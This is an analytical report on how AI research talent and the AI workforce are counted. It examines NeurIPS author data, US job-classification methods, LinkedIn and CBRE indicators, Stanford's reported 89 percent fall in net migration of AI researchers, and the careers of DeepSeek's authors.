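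The Economist, however, reports that among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Part of this rise is probably real, since newly qualified researchers have fewer ties and can move more easily than the established researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed. But each year's figure includes only people who published at NeurIPS that year, which can inflate it. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers finish doctorates in America, 20 return to China and 80 stay. If all 20 returners publish at NeurIPS but only half of those who stayed do, because the rest work for companies that keep their research secret, returners make up 20 of the 60 authors, or 33 percent, even though only 20 percent of the group returned. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by looking up everyone in their sample, whether or not they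 still published.

### Whether NeurIPS authors are an elite

The Carnegie Endowment calls NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, and MacroPolo described them as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. MacroPolo's percentage seems to come from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6 percent in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. But that rate is a percentage of submitted papers, so it excludes researchers who submitted none, and people who submit several have a better chance of getting in. If each paper has a one-in-four chance and the decisions are independent, someone with five submissions has a 76 percent chance of at least one acceptance.

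The conference has also grown, accepting four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the 2026 main track alone. The 2025 main track apparently accepted 5,290 papers (the figure from KrASIA) out of 21,575 submissions. That is 24.5 percent, so NeurIPS has kept its standard relative to the papers it receives. But NeurIPS authors number more than 25,000, so they are elite only in a loose sense, and their national composition may differ from that of the best thousand.

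Evidence from earlier years suggests that stricter definitions of top talent favour the United States. NeurIPS picks a small number of papers for oral presentation, and MacroPolo treated their authors as the top 2 percent. In 2018, 10 of these 113 authors were Chinese-born, or 9 percent, compared with about a quarter of all authors. According to MacroPolo, all ten worked at US institutions or were about to join one. For the 2022 conference MacroPolo traced all 955 authors in this group, and the United States was still "far and away the leading destination" for them. China does better under looser definitions, and the data firm Digital Science, cited by The Economist, finds more active AI researchers there than in America, Britain and Europe combined. China may by now lead in oral presentations too, but Carnegie's headline shares cover all authors, so they cannot be used to tell whether it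 does.

Author lists have also grown, from an average of 3.9 names per sampled paper in 2019 to 4.7 in 2022 and more than six in The Economist's sample for 2025. The tracker counts each author as one whole person, whether they had the main idea or ran one experiment. Counting only lead authors removes the extra names, but in machine learning the lead author is often a doctoral student whose supervisor is listed last, so the count partly measures where students are.

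Students make up a large part of the pool. In its first report, MacroPolo calculated that sending home all international students would remove over 60 percent of top-tier AI students in the United States and nearly 20 percent of all its top-tier researchers, which implies that almost a third of those researchers were students. Digital Science, which covers a broader group than NeurIPS authors, puts the student share at 47 percent in China and about 30 percent in the West. Students do much of the research at universities, so they belong in the count. But a student who is still in Beijing counts as retained, even if she leaves next year for a job in London. This raises the retention rate of countries whose research communities are young and growing.

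NeurIPS also covers only part of the field. In 2026 the other two large machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, together published 11,707 papers, about 50% more than the main track of NeurIPS. Many researchers publish at all three, so leaving out ICML and ICLR may not change national shares much. MacroPolo said in 2019 that it planned to add other conferences, citations and machine learning contests to its measures. It later decided against citations, partly because groups of researchers can inflate them by citing one another.

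Secrecy at American companies is a more serious problem, because America's best researchers increasingly work in laboratories that publish little. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that Chinese companies, which tend to release their models openly, may also be more willing to publish. China's lead in Carnegie's count is about 1,650 people when scaled up to all authors. The two countries are level if the United States has that many more researchers of the same standard who don't publish at NeurIPS than China does.

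Nobody has a full list of those researchers, and the share with Chinese origins or education varies between the partial lists and the NeurIPS data. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes designers and marketing staff. A leaked list of researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of them as being from China. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China.

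Growing secrecy could also produce a false trend. If a quarter of the US-based authors in Carnegie's 2022 data stopped publishing, while nobody moved and nobody new arrived, the US share would fall from 46.4 to 39.4 percent, more than half of the drop that Carnegie found. China's share would rise only from 27.1 to 30.7 percent, about a quarter of its actual gain. Secrecy on that scale could thus explain much of the apparent US decline, but most of China's rise must have come from new Chinese authors.

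## Counting AI jobs and AI skills in the workforce

Conference author lists leave out most of the people who build AI systems, because few of them publish. Labour economists count these people from job postings, online profiles and official employment statistics, and their totals depend heavily on how they define an AI job. In an extreme case, CSET's *The U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus and Mutis, 2021) put the number of AI workers in the United States at 14 million in 2018. When Rathinam and Kinoshita recounted for CSET in June 2026, they found about 519,000. Applying the old definition to current data, they got nearly 28 million, 54 times as many.

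### Occupations, skills and tasks

In an occupation-based count, researchers pick the occupations they consider relevant to AI from a government list and count everyone in them. In a skills-based count, they list skills, such as machine learning or a particular software library, and count every job posting or profile that mentions one. In a task-based count, they count people according to what they do at work, which in practice means reading the duties described in a posting.

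Suppose a hospital advertises for a software developer to maintain its appointment system, and asks for experience with Microsoft Copilot. An occupation-based count would normally include this job because software development is on the list of occupations. A skills-based count would also include it because the advertisement mentions Copilot. A task-based count would leave it out because the developer will not build any AI. Suppose the same hospital also wants a doctor to train a model that finds tumours in scans. Medicine is not on CSET's old list of AI occupations, so an occupation-based count would miss this job. A task-based count would include it, but a skills-based count would do so only if the advertisement named a listed skill.

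CSET points out that the older methods have advantages. Occupational codes change slowly and match census data on pay, education and location, so researchers can follow the same group for years. Skills lists include new tools almost as soon as employers ask for them. But they also reflect fashions, and a burst of postings that mention generative AI may show only that employers like the term.

### Fourteen million AI workers

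Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to know how many people could work on AI, including those who would first need minor training. They searched the US Labor Department's descriptions of each occupation for keywords, which ranged from "machine learning" to "data", "product" and "test". They then reviewed the matches by hand, kept 54 occupations, and counted every worker in each.

| Group | Examples | Workers in 2018 |
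|---|---|---|
| Technical Team 1 | Software developers, programmers, statisticians | 4.76 million |
| Technical Team 2 | Mechanical engineers, economists, computer support staff | 3.01 million |
| Product Team | Project managers, graphic designers, aircraft mechanics | 4.35 million |
| Commercial Team | Marketing managers, purchasing agents, sales engineers | 1.91 million |

Aircraft mechanics qualified because, with a little training, they could build or repair machines that contain AI. The 14 million people counted also include office machine repairers and 312,220 data entry keyers, but only 31,090 computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research. The count leaves out all university teachers, and therefore most of the professors who do AI research, because the Census Bureau does not separate computer science professors from professors of other subjects.

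Gehlhaus and Mutis acknowledged that not everyone they counted worked on AI. A government planning training courses might want to know how many people could move into the field, but the total is close to useless as a measure of research capacity. It would rise if hospitals hired more administrators, since the 54 occupations include 730,700 medical and health services managers.

The increase from 14 million to nearly 28 million is probably not all growth in these occupations. If it were, their share of American workers would have risen from 9 percent in 2018 to about 16 percent now. A change of data source may explain much of the doubling. Gehlhaus and Mutis used a Census Bureau survey, while Rathinam and Kinoshita used online worker profiles collected by the labour-data company Lightcast, which has its own way of classifying occupations.

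### One skill is enough

The most widely used skills-based count also comes from Lightcast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the annual survey, Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it names at least one of more than 300 AI skills. The list includes deep reinforcement learning and PyTorch, a programming library for building models, as well as ChatGPT, optical character recognition, "Interactive Kiosk" and "Servomotor".

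By Lightcast's rule, 2.56 percent of US job postings in 2025 were for AI jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita applied CSET's rule to Lightcast postings from the same year and found 331,445 AI development jobs, or 0.8 percent. Stanford HAI reports 170,881 AI postings in California, or 17.18 percent of the national AI total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. Lightcast's rule therefore includes three times as many postings as CSET's, and most of the additional ones are probably for people who will use AI or work near it without building it.

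The skills-based count is also a doubtful guide to where AI research happens. AI jobs made up 6.18 percent of postings in Washington, D.C., the highest share in the country, compared with 4.26 percent in California. Washington's higher share probably reflects demand for people who can apply AI in government, consulting and similar work, rather than a greater role for AI research in its economy.

### What counts as building AI

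CSET's new count covers AI development jobs, which Rathinam and Kinoshita define as roles that require specialised AI knowledge and directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems. The experts who labelled the job postings used two questions to settle difficult cases.

| Does the role directly contribute to developing AI systems? | Requires technical AI skills | May require them | Does not require them |
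|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | In | In | In |
| Maybe | In | Out | Out |
| No | Out | Out | Out |

The definition includes a project manager on a technical AI team, because the team could not develop its system without one, but excludes a cloud database administrator, because she maintains general infrastructure and needs no AI-specific skills. AI skills alone do not qualify a job. Rathinam and Kinoshita mention a posting for a generative AI engineer that the classifier did not count because the main duty was to teach clients about AI development.

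The matrix is looser than the written definition. The definition requires both AI knowledge and a direct contribution, but the top row of the matrix includes people who contribute directly without needing technical AI skills. This may be sensible for a study of the labour market, since AI teams need managers. More importantly, both versions treat research and engineering alike, so a scientist who invents a training method and an engineer who installs a finished model on a company's servers each count as one AI development worker.

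### How the classifier learned to read postings

Lightcast's data contain 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026, far too many for experts to read. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier, a program that sorts each posting into "AI development" or "other", in the following steps:

1. They drew 56,000 postings, some at random from the whole collection and some at random from those that mention AI or machine learning.
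2. Experts read 1,023 of these and labelled 230 as AI development jobs.
3. The team wrote more than 60 labelling rules. Some look for phrases: "build machine learning pipelines" suggests an AI development job, while the job title "attorney" suggests the opposite. Others ask a language model to judge the duties, for example whether a business analyst will help to develop an AI product or just build dashboards.
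4. Software called Snorkel Flow compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each of 50,000 postings a provisional label.
5. The team used those labels to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each feature of the text a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability.

This approach, called weak supervision, turns about a thousand expert judgements into 50,000 training examples, but the additional examples are only as good as the rules. If no rule covers research jobs with unusual titles, the classifier is unlikely to learn to recognise them.

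The classifier found 1.6 million AI development postings in the full collection, 0.3 percent of the total. CSET's old method found 80 million in the same data. Classifying postings by their duties also gave different results for occupations that sound alike. The classifier accepted 94 percent of postings for machine learning engineers, 66 percent of those for general AI engineers and 52 percent of those for data scientists.

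### A test on 108 postings

To test the classifier, experts labelled another 108 postings and compared their labels with the classifier's. Rathinam and Kinoshita report a precision of 86.0 percent (the share of accepted postings that are AI development jobs) and a recall of 95.6 percent (the share of AI development jobs that the classifier finds).

The paper's text gives the number of AI development jobs in the test as 45, but its results table lists 63, along with 45 other jobs. The text must be right, because finding 43 of 45 jobs gives the reported recall of 95.6 percent, and no whole number out of 63 does. The other reported figures also fit a total of 45, and together they show how the classifier labeled all 108 postings.

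| Experts' label | Classifier accepted | Classifier rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | 43 | 2 | 45 |
| Other | 7 | 56 | 63 |

The classifier was right about 99 postings, or 91.7 percent. But it wrongly accepted seven of the 63 that the experts had rejected, an error rate of 11 percent. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted more than 50 million postings in the full collection. It accepted only 1.6 million in total, so it must make this mistake on fewer than one in 300 ordinary postings.

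The test postings were much harder to classify than typical ones. Forty-two percent were AI development jobs, and many of the rest probably resembled them, because the team had deliberately included postings that mention AI. Most postings are for jobs such as driver, nurse or shop assistant, which almost any classifier would reject.

This result is encouraging, but it does not measure the classifier's precision in real use. Out of 100,000 ordinary postings, the classifier accepts about 330. If it wrongly accepts 3 in every 10,000 postings, about 30 of the 330 are mistakes and its precision is 91 percent. At 15 in every 10,000, about 150 are mistakes and its precision is 55 percent. A test with 63 rejected postings, drawn from a harder mix, cannot distinguish between these two error rates.

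CSET could estimate the share of false positives with fairly little effort. Experts would need to read a few hundred of the 1.6 million accepted postings, chosen at random, and count the mistakes. Schons and colleagues corrected for the same problem in their search of consulting firms. Rathinam and Kinoshita did not, so nobody knows how far false positives inflate their totals.

### From postings to people

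A posting is an attempt to hire someone. To estimate how many AI development workers there are, Rathinam and Kinoshita calculated

*E* = Σ (*a* / *p*) × *n*,

where *a* is the number of AI development postings in an occupation, *p* is the number of all postings in that occupation, and *n* is the number of people who work in it. The symbol Σ means that they added up the results for every occupation. In the example below, the first two percentages are CSET's and the other inputs are invented.

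| Occupation | AI share of postings | People employed | Estimated AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 94% | 20,000 | 18,800 |
| Data scientist | 52% | 200,000 | 104,000 |
| Software developer | 5% | 1,500,000 | 75,000 |
| Total | | 1,720,000 | 197,800 |

Small errors matter most in large occupations. If the correct share for software developers were 3 percent instead of 5, the total would fall by 30,000, which is more than the number of machine learning engineers in the example. False positives in the classifier would inflate the total, since even a few wrongly accepted postings in a huge occupation add thousands of workers.

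The formula assumes that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's workforce as of its postings. Rathinam and Kinoshita cite earlier research in support but say that nobody has tested the assumption directly for AI roles. The assumption is likely to fail when a specialism is growing fast. Suppose 1,000 people work in an occupation and 100 of them develop AI. During the year, employers advertise 40 AI jobs because they are expanding and 90 non-AI jobs to replace people who leave. AI jobs are 31 percent of postings but only 10 percent of the workforce, so the formula gives about 310 AI workers instead of 100.

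The estimate of 519,000 also depends on which years' postings Rathinam and Kinoshita used to calculate the shares, which they do not specify. AI development jobs made up 0.3 percent of all postings since 2010, but 0.8 percent in 2025 alone. If Rathinam and Kinoshita pooled all the years, switching to 2025 could more than double the estimate, assuming the share rose about equally in every occupation. The 2025 share might be too high because of the growth effect just described, while the pooled share includes many years when AI jobs were rarer. The 519,000 figure is therefore rough, and the true number could plausibly be half or twice that.

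CSET now also uses the classifier for its public data. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* (2026) announces the switch for this tool, which maps AI employment across US regions. If regions follow the national pattern, the change in method would typically make a region's count of AI workers about 98 percent lower than in the old version.

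### The same methods in other countries

The OECD's earlier study of its member countries used essentially the same formula, but with AI skills in place of CSET's classifier. It estimated the AI workforce at roughly 0.3 percent of employment, the same share that Rathinam and Kinoshita found for the United States. The match is weak evidence that either figure is right, because the studies cover different years and places. Both estimates also depend on job postings reflecting the existing workforce, so they could both be too high or both too low.

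*China's AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues, 2022) analysed 6.8 million job postings in China from the first half of 2021. Under CSET's occupation-based definition, more than 30 percent of them, or over two million, were AI-related. A search for AI keywords within the most relevant technical occupations found only 36,000 postings, which was 10 percent of the postings in those occupations and about 0.5 percent of the whole sample. Narrowing the definition cut the count by a factor of more than 50, much as it did in the United States.

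These figures do not show whether China or the United States has more AI workers. The postings came from four Chinese job boards, and Gehlhaus and colleagues warn against direct comparisons because the sample is not representative in the same way as the American data. They also found that most of the AI-related postings were for junior staff, and suggest this may be because employers find experienced people through referrals, social networks and universities. If that is true of AI researchers generally, job postings will miss many of the people who matter most to research capacity.

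### LinkedIn's indicators

LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion members, and Stanford HAI publishes several indicators based on their profiles. Like Element AI's searches, these indicators depend on what people write about themselves. LinkedIn divides AI skills into "AI engineering", which covers designing, building and running AI systems, and "AI literacy", which covers understanding and using them.

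| Indicator | What LinkedIn measures | Latest values |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI skill penetration | How common AI skills are among the skills typical of each occupation, compared with the global average for the same occupations | India 2.95, United States 2.02, Germany 1.83 |
| AI talent concentration | AI talent as a share of a country's LinkedIn members | Israel 2.10%, Singapore 1.82%, United States 0.88% |
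| Relative AI hiring rate | How much faster hiring of AI talent grew than hiring in general | Indonesia 31.7%, United States 9.0% |

None of these is a headcount. To calculate skill penetration, LinkedIn finds the 50 skills most characteristic of an occupation, giving less weight to skills that are common everywhere, such as Microsoft Word. If four of the 50 skills typical of engineers are AI skills, penetration among engineers is 8 percent, but this does not mean that 8 percent of engineers have AI skills. A value of 2.95 for India means AI skills are almost three times as prominent there as in the same occupations worldwide, and a small country could score as high as a large one.

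Talent concentration does count people, but divides the count by LinkedIn membership. The US figure of 0.88 percent would put the country outside the top 15, even though it ranks second in skill penetration. Part of the reason may be who joins LinkedIn. If Americans in all kinds of jobs join, but in another country mainly office workers and engineers do, the US percentage will be lower even if AI specialists are equally common in both workforces.

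LinkedIn has also changed whom it counts as AI talent. *LinkedIn data*, an OECD note, defines AI talent as members who work in an AI job. LinkedIn now counts any member who lists at least two AI engineering skills or has ever held an AI job. A data scientist who became a teacher ten years ago still counts if her old job is on her profile. According to Stanford HAI, the fastest-growing "AI engineering" skills in the United States in 2025 were AI agents, AI productivity and AI strategy. A management consultant who lists the last two therefore counts as AI talent, even if he has never trained a model.

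The hiring rate is the share of LinkedIn members who started with a new employer in a given period. LinkedIn compares the year-over-year change in this rate for AI talent with the change for all members. The result can be positive even when the AI hiring rate falls. If the general rate drops by 10 percent and the rate for AI talent drops by 2 percent, AI hiring has grown by 9 percent relative to overall hiring (0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09), which is about the figure reported for the United States in 2025. Stanford HAI's appendix illustrates the same indicator with a US figure of 24.7 percent, so anyone quoting that figure may want to check which period it covers.

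### CBRE's growing AI workforce

The property company CBRE publishes what looks more like an ordinary headcount. CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) puts the number of technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in mid-2026, up 45 percent in a year. The State of AI (2026), an online publication, gives CBRE's earlier totals as 517,000 in mid-2025 and roughly 325,000 in mid-2024, which means the number more than doubled in two years.

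The technology workforce as a whole grew only slightly. CBRE defines tech talent as skilled workers in more than 20 occupations, including software developers and hardware engineers. US employment in these occupations rose by 1.1 percent in 2024 and 1.8 percent in 2025, a total of about 173,000 jobs, while the number of people with AI skills rose by 426,000. The periods differ by several months and only the AI figures include Canada, but neither difference is large enough to explain the gap.

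The State of AI concludes that the AI figures cannot be measuring hiring, and that existing workers who acquired new skills or titles account for the difference. This is probably right about a large part of the growth, but the comparison does not prove it, because net job growth leaves out people who replace others. If 3 percent of America's roughly six million technology workers left each year, and graduates with AI skills took all their places, the AI workforce would gain about 360,000 people in two years with no increase in the total number of jobs.

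CBRE's explanation supports the view that many people only changed their skills or roles. It reports that AI jobs grew by over 20,000 in a year in both New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because employers were "converting existing jobs to AI-skilled roles". The 2025 edition of its report attributed most of that year's increase to employers retraining or redeploying staff. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* (2026) points out that CBRE does not give separate totals for new hires and converted jobs.

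When a bank programmer learns to build systems with language models, the region has probably gained a practitioner rather than a researcher. She has still become more useful to her employer, and CBRE's customers may care little about how she got her title, because they want to know where companies will need offices.

### Finding the researchers

Even CSET's narrow count covers people who build AI systems, most of whom are probably not researchers. Data scientists and data engineers are the most common occupations among the 519,000, and managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, are also a large group. Nearly 45 percent of job postings for AI development are for data scientists, data engineers, software developers and machine learning engineers. Some people with these titles do research, but the classifier does not identify which ones.

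About 8,800 NeurIPS authors worked in the United States in 2025, equal to less than 2 percent of CSET's AI development workforce. The NeurIPS figure misses many researchers and includes some students who would not appear in employment data. But even if the true number of AI researchers were ten times as high, it would equal only about a sixth of CSET's count.

The federal occupation code for computer and information research scientists is a poor way to count AI researchers because it covers all of computer science and leaves out most professors. In 2018, people under this code earned about $102,000 a year on average, less than the $112,000 that software developers earned. AI researchers at large technology companies earned far more than either group, so many of them were probably classified under another code.

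A better count could start with CSET's method and have experts label each AI development posting a second time, according to whether the job involves producing new methods or findings. They would need to read many more postings than last time. If one in ten of the 230 AI development jobs they found were a research job, they would have only 23 examples, too few to train a reliable classifier. This count would still miss researchers whom companies recruit without advertising.

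Linking employment records to research output would avoid that problem, at least for people who publish papers, release code or are credited on a model. The data firm Zeki, one of Stanford HAI's sources, takes roughly this approach. It lists 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to research, data repositories or new models, as opposed to "just applying existing technology". That is about 25 times the number of NeurIPS authors in 2025, so the standard for a contribution must be fairly low. Even a strict list would show only who has done research at some point, not how much of their time they spend on it now. Measuring that would require asking employers, as national statistical offices already do in their R&D surveys.

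## The reported fall in AI researchers moving to the United States

In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The claim appears in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the Index, and among the main takeaways of the full report. But the chart behind it shows arrivals minus departures, which can fall sharply even when arrivals hardly change.

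The press repeated the claim as Stanford had worded it. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, wrote in Fortune that the number of AI scholars moving to America had dropped by 89 percent, under a headline that described the flow as "slowing to a trickle", but added that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) set the 89 percent beside an Indian "net outflow" of −16.9 without giving the unit. Lynch (2026), in Stanford's own news summary, *Inside the AI Index*, made the same mistake as the journalists by describing the figure as a fall in the number of scholars moving to the United States.

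### Who is in the data

The figures come from Zeki, a British talent analytics company that lists contributors to AI research and models outside China. It reconstructs their careers from public web pages and purchased data. The AI Index calls these contributors "AI authors and inventors" and covers 21 countries.

In 2025, 220,520 of them were in the United States, 42 percent of the total for the 21 countries. India had 50,460 and Germany had 48,520. Relative to population, Switzerland had the most, with 110.5 per 100,000 inhabitants, followed by Singapore with 109.5. The United States had 64.8.

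Stanford HAI also writes that the United States is home to more AI talent than any other country. Zeki's data cannot support this, because they leave out China, the country most likely to have more. China was ahead in the Carnegie Endowment's count of NeurIPS authors, though the order could be different under Zeki's much broader definition.

### Arrivals minus departures

The AI Index measures mobility by net flow, the number of people who move into a country minus the number who move out. For the United States, net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 89 percent figure almost certainly describes a fall in net flow, because the chapter gives no figures for arrivals alone and Stanford's website displays the net-flow chart directly under the claim. If so, net flow was about 236 in 2017 (26 / 0.11) and about 130 in 2024 (26 / 0.20).

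Very different changes in arrivals could produce the same fall in net flow. In every row of this table, which uses invented numbers, net flow drops from 236 to 26.

| What changed | 2017: arrivals, departures | 2025: arrivals, departures | Change in arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly departures | 1,000, 764 | 980, 954 | −2% |
| Only arrivals, with many people leaving | 1,000, 764 | 790, 764 | −21% |
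| Only arrivals, with few people leaving | 300, 64 | 90, 64 | −70% |
| Arrivals and departures in proportion | 300, 64 | 33, 7 | −89% |

Arrivals fell by 89 percent only if departures fell by 89 percent too, or if nobody left in either year. If the first row is closest to the truth, America attracts almost as many people as before but has trouble keeping them, so making entry easier would do little to help.

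Percentage changes are also hard to interpret when a net figure is close to zero. If American net flow fell from 26 to −10 next year, the same calculation would give a drop of 138 percent, but a number of arrivals cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Stanford HAI's statement that the decline is accelerating has a related problem. Net flow fell by about 195 between 2022 and 2024, or about 97 a year, and then by 104 the following year. The pace hardly changed, but the percentage grew because the starting value was smaller.

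### About 312 people a year

The AI Index does not give the unit for the figure 26.0. Stanford HAI describes Zeki's method in the appendix to the full report, but confirms only that the trends are 12-month moving averages.

The chart's unit must be people per month. The chart gives a value to two decimal places for each of the 21 countries, and every value is a whole number of twelfths, rounded. The British figure of 5.17 is 62/12, and India's −16.92 is −203/12. Adding up whole people over twelve months and dividing by twelve produces this pattern. Only 12 of the 100 possible two-digit endings fit it, so 21 matches cannot be luck. A value of 26.00 therefore means a net gain of 312 people over a year.

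| Country | Value on the chart | Net change over 12 months | Share of the country's AI authors and inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.00 | +312 | +0.14% |
| United Kingdom | 5.17 | +62 | +0.18% |
| Germany | −2.42 | −29 | −0.06% |
| Canada | −7.08 | −85 | −0.27% |
| India | −16.92 | −203 | −0.40% |

The "brain drain" in ThePrint's headline is a net loss of about 200 people from a pool of 50,000. This figure does not establish ThePrint's conclusion that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, because a net figure does not show how many people left and the data also omit China.

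The US net gain from migration peaked at about 3,900 people a year in 2022 and has since fallen by roughly 3,600, or 1.6 percent of the US talent pool. One year at the lower rate would barely affect how much research the country can do. Ten years would leave it with about 36,000 fewer people than if the 2022 rate had continued, and the effect could be larger if the missing people were unusually good.

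The 21 values also add up to a net gain of only four people, since the United States gained 312 and the other 20 countries together lost 308. It seems more likely that Zeki's mobility figures leave out most moves between these countries and the rest of the world than that those moves happened to cancel out. If so, a student who goes from Beijing or Tehran to Stanford does not count as an arrival, even though Chinese universities trained many of the AI researchers who work in America.

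India probably accounts for much of the change. The scale on its chart runs down to −350, almost as far below zero as the American scale runs above it, while the other 19 countries all fit between −40 and 40. Stanford HAI says India's net outflow shrank sharply near the end of the period. This suggests that the American peak consisted largely of people from India, and that either fewer now come or more go home.

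### Moves that nobody has recorded yet

People often change jobs months before they update their online profiles. Until they do, Zeki assumes they still live at their last known location. Zeki therefore undercounts both recent arrivals and recent departures, which pushes its estimate of net flow towards zero. It averages the figures over 12 months to make them less volatile, but this does not correct for the missing moves.

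If the United States actually gained 100 people a month but 40 percent of moves had not yet reached the data, the chart would show a gain of 60. Slow updating could explain the whole fall from 130 to 26 only if four-fifths of the 2025 moves were missing, assuming the 2024 data were complete. That seems too many, but a smaller gap could still have exaggerated the 80 percent drop.

The way Zeki finds people may add to the problem. A student who moves to the United States in 2025 and publishes her first AI paper in 2027 won't appear in the dataset until then, when her career history will add an arrival to the 2025 figures. Students who moved in 2017 have had eight years to publish, so they are more likely to be in the dataset already.

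An earlier version of the chart is consistent with this kind of revision. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) covered Zeki's April 2025 edition, which already showed equal arrivals and departures. The AI Index, published a year later, gives a net gain of 26 a month for 2025 and implies a net gain of about 130 a month for 2024. If the two versions cover roughly the same months, Zeki later found more arrivals than it had first recorded.

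But Zeki also changed whom it covered, so late updates may not be the reason. The 2024 dataset had 140,000 people (HRTech Cube, 2024). The 2025 edition had about 800,000 in 115 countries, and the AI Index version has 658,000. According to the news site DIGIT, the 2025 edition placed 322,000 top AI professionals in the United States, about 101,000 more than the AI Index does. That difference is too large to be a year's emigration and is more than 300 times the net flow in the headline, so comparing values across editions would be a mistake. The AI Index presumably avoids this by calculating every year's figure from a single edition.

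Zeki's forecasts have not matched its own data. Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that in 2025 the United States would stop being the destination of choice for top AI talent, and that India would become a consumer of such talent instead of a provider. In the AI Index figures for that year, the United States had the largest net gain of the 21 countries and India had the largest net loss.

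### Other evidence on who moved

US visa and enrolment records would be a better measure of arrivals than Zeki's data because they don't depend on people updating their profiles, but they would not show who does AI research. Studies of job moves cover a group closer to AI researchers, but most also depend on profile updates.

The consultancy BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) counts 315,000 people worldwide with a degree and at least one AI skill who moved to another country in 2025, 12 percent fewer than in 2024. The United States remained the leading destination, but BCG (2026) says it lost some of its share. Arrivals there in this category therefore fell by somewhat more than 12 percent, far less than 80 percent.

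BCG's AI category is much broader than Zeki's, since data science alone is enough to qualify. BCG's figures for people with doctorates may be a better guide to researchers, although they cover every subject. Moves by people with doctorates fell by 19 percent worldwide, but the share going to the United States rose by 1.2 percentage points, so US arrivals fell by less than 19 percent. Arrivals of AI researchers could have fallen much more than this, but there is no sign of a collapse in BCG's figures.

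BCG has also confused net and gross flows. Its report on AI talent from the previous year (BCG, 2025) estimated that the United States had a net inflow of 32,000 AI workers over three years. The web version says the country "welcomed" more than 32,000 foreign AI workers, which would be the number of arrivals.

Data on moves across the Atlantic give Stanford's claim more support. Interface found that, for the first time in years, more AI talent now moves from the United States to Europe than the other way. Science|Business (2026) reports that moves by tech workers have slowed in both directions, but most steeply towards the United States, and that Europe's net gain is very small. The reversal therefore came from a fall in arrivals in the United States rather than a rise in departures.

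Interface's figures for India seem to contradict the reported fall. People with a first degree from India made up 15.6 percent of AI talent in the United States in 2024 and 19.0 percent in 2025. This would be surprising if arrivals from India had nearly stopped, although the share can also rise because other people leave. Interface's annual changes are not very reliable either. They include a 117 percent rise in Italy's AI researchers and engineers and a 45 percent fall in France's, and Science|Business warns that some of these swings may come from the method.

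BCG and Interface are not independent sources. Interface uses profiles collected by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, and so does BCG, according to the Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025* (2025). Late updates to these profiles could cause both to undercount recent moves.

Researchers can track moves through the addresses on published papers instead of profiles. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) does this for graduates in all the sciences. It flags a possible move when someone publishes more papers in a year from foreign institutions than from American ones, and its main analysis is limited to people with at least five papers. Its finding that a quarter eventually leave suggests that departures are common enough to make net flow a poor measure of arrivals. This method is also slow, because a move is visible only after the person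 publishes from the new address.

The evidence suggests that fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than a few years ago, but probably not 89 percent fewer. The timing makes some explanations unlikely. According to Tech.co, Zeki blamed cuts to federal science funding, less hiring by large companies and other countries' efforts to build their own AI industries. The funding cuts came in February 2025, but net flow began to fall in late 2022, and about two-thirds of the drop from the peak had happened by 2024. The $100,000 charge for H-1B work visas was announced even later, in September 2025.

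## The researchers behind DeepSeek's models

Gaining or losing a few hundred researchers a year barely changes the size of a large country's AI talent pool, but it could matter a great deal if a few hundred people are enough to build a leading AI model. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test case because its papers list the people who worked on its models, including those who labelled the data.

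In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, they added two more papers, bringing the total to 356 people. They concluded that China now produces leading researchers who never pass through the United States, and that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Their data support the first conclusion much better than the second.

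### Rebuilding careers from published papers

Zegart and Johnston looked up each author in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their papers, citations and institutions. They ordered each person's institutions by date and treated the result as a career history. Someone whose papers carry a Beijing address until 2018, a Los Angeles address in 2019 and a Beijing address afterwards would count as having gone to America and returned.

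Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors, and 201 of those profiles listed an institution. The other ten people averaged fewer than five publications and were probably junior. DeepSeek's first paper also named 53 support staff in business, compliance, design and data annotation without crediting them as authors, and the study includes only the 40 listed as authors on a later paper.

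| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Never affiliated outside China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

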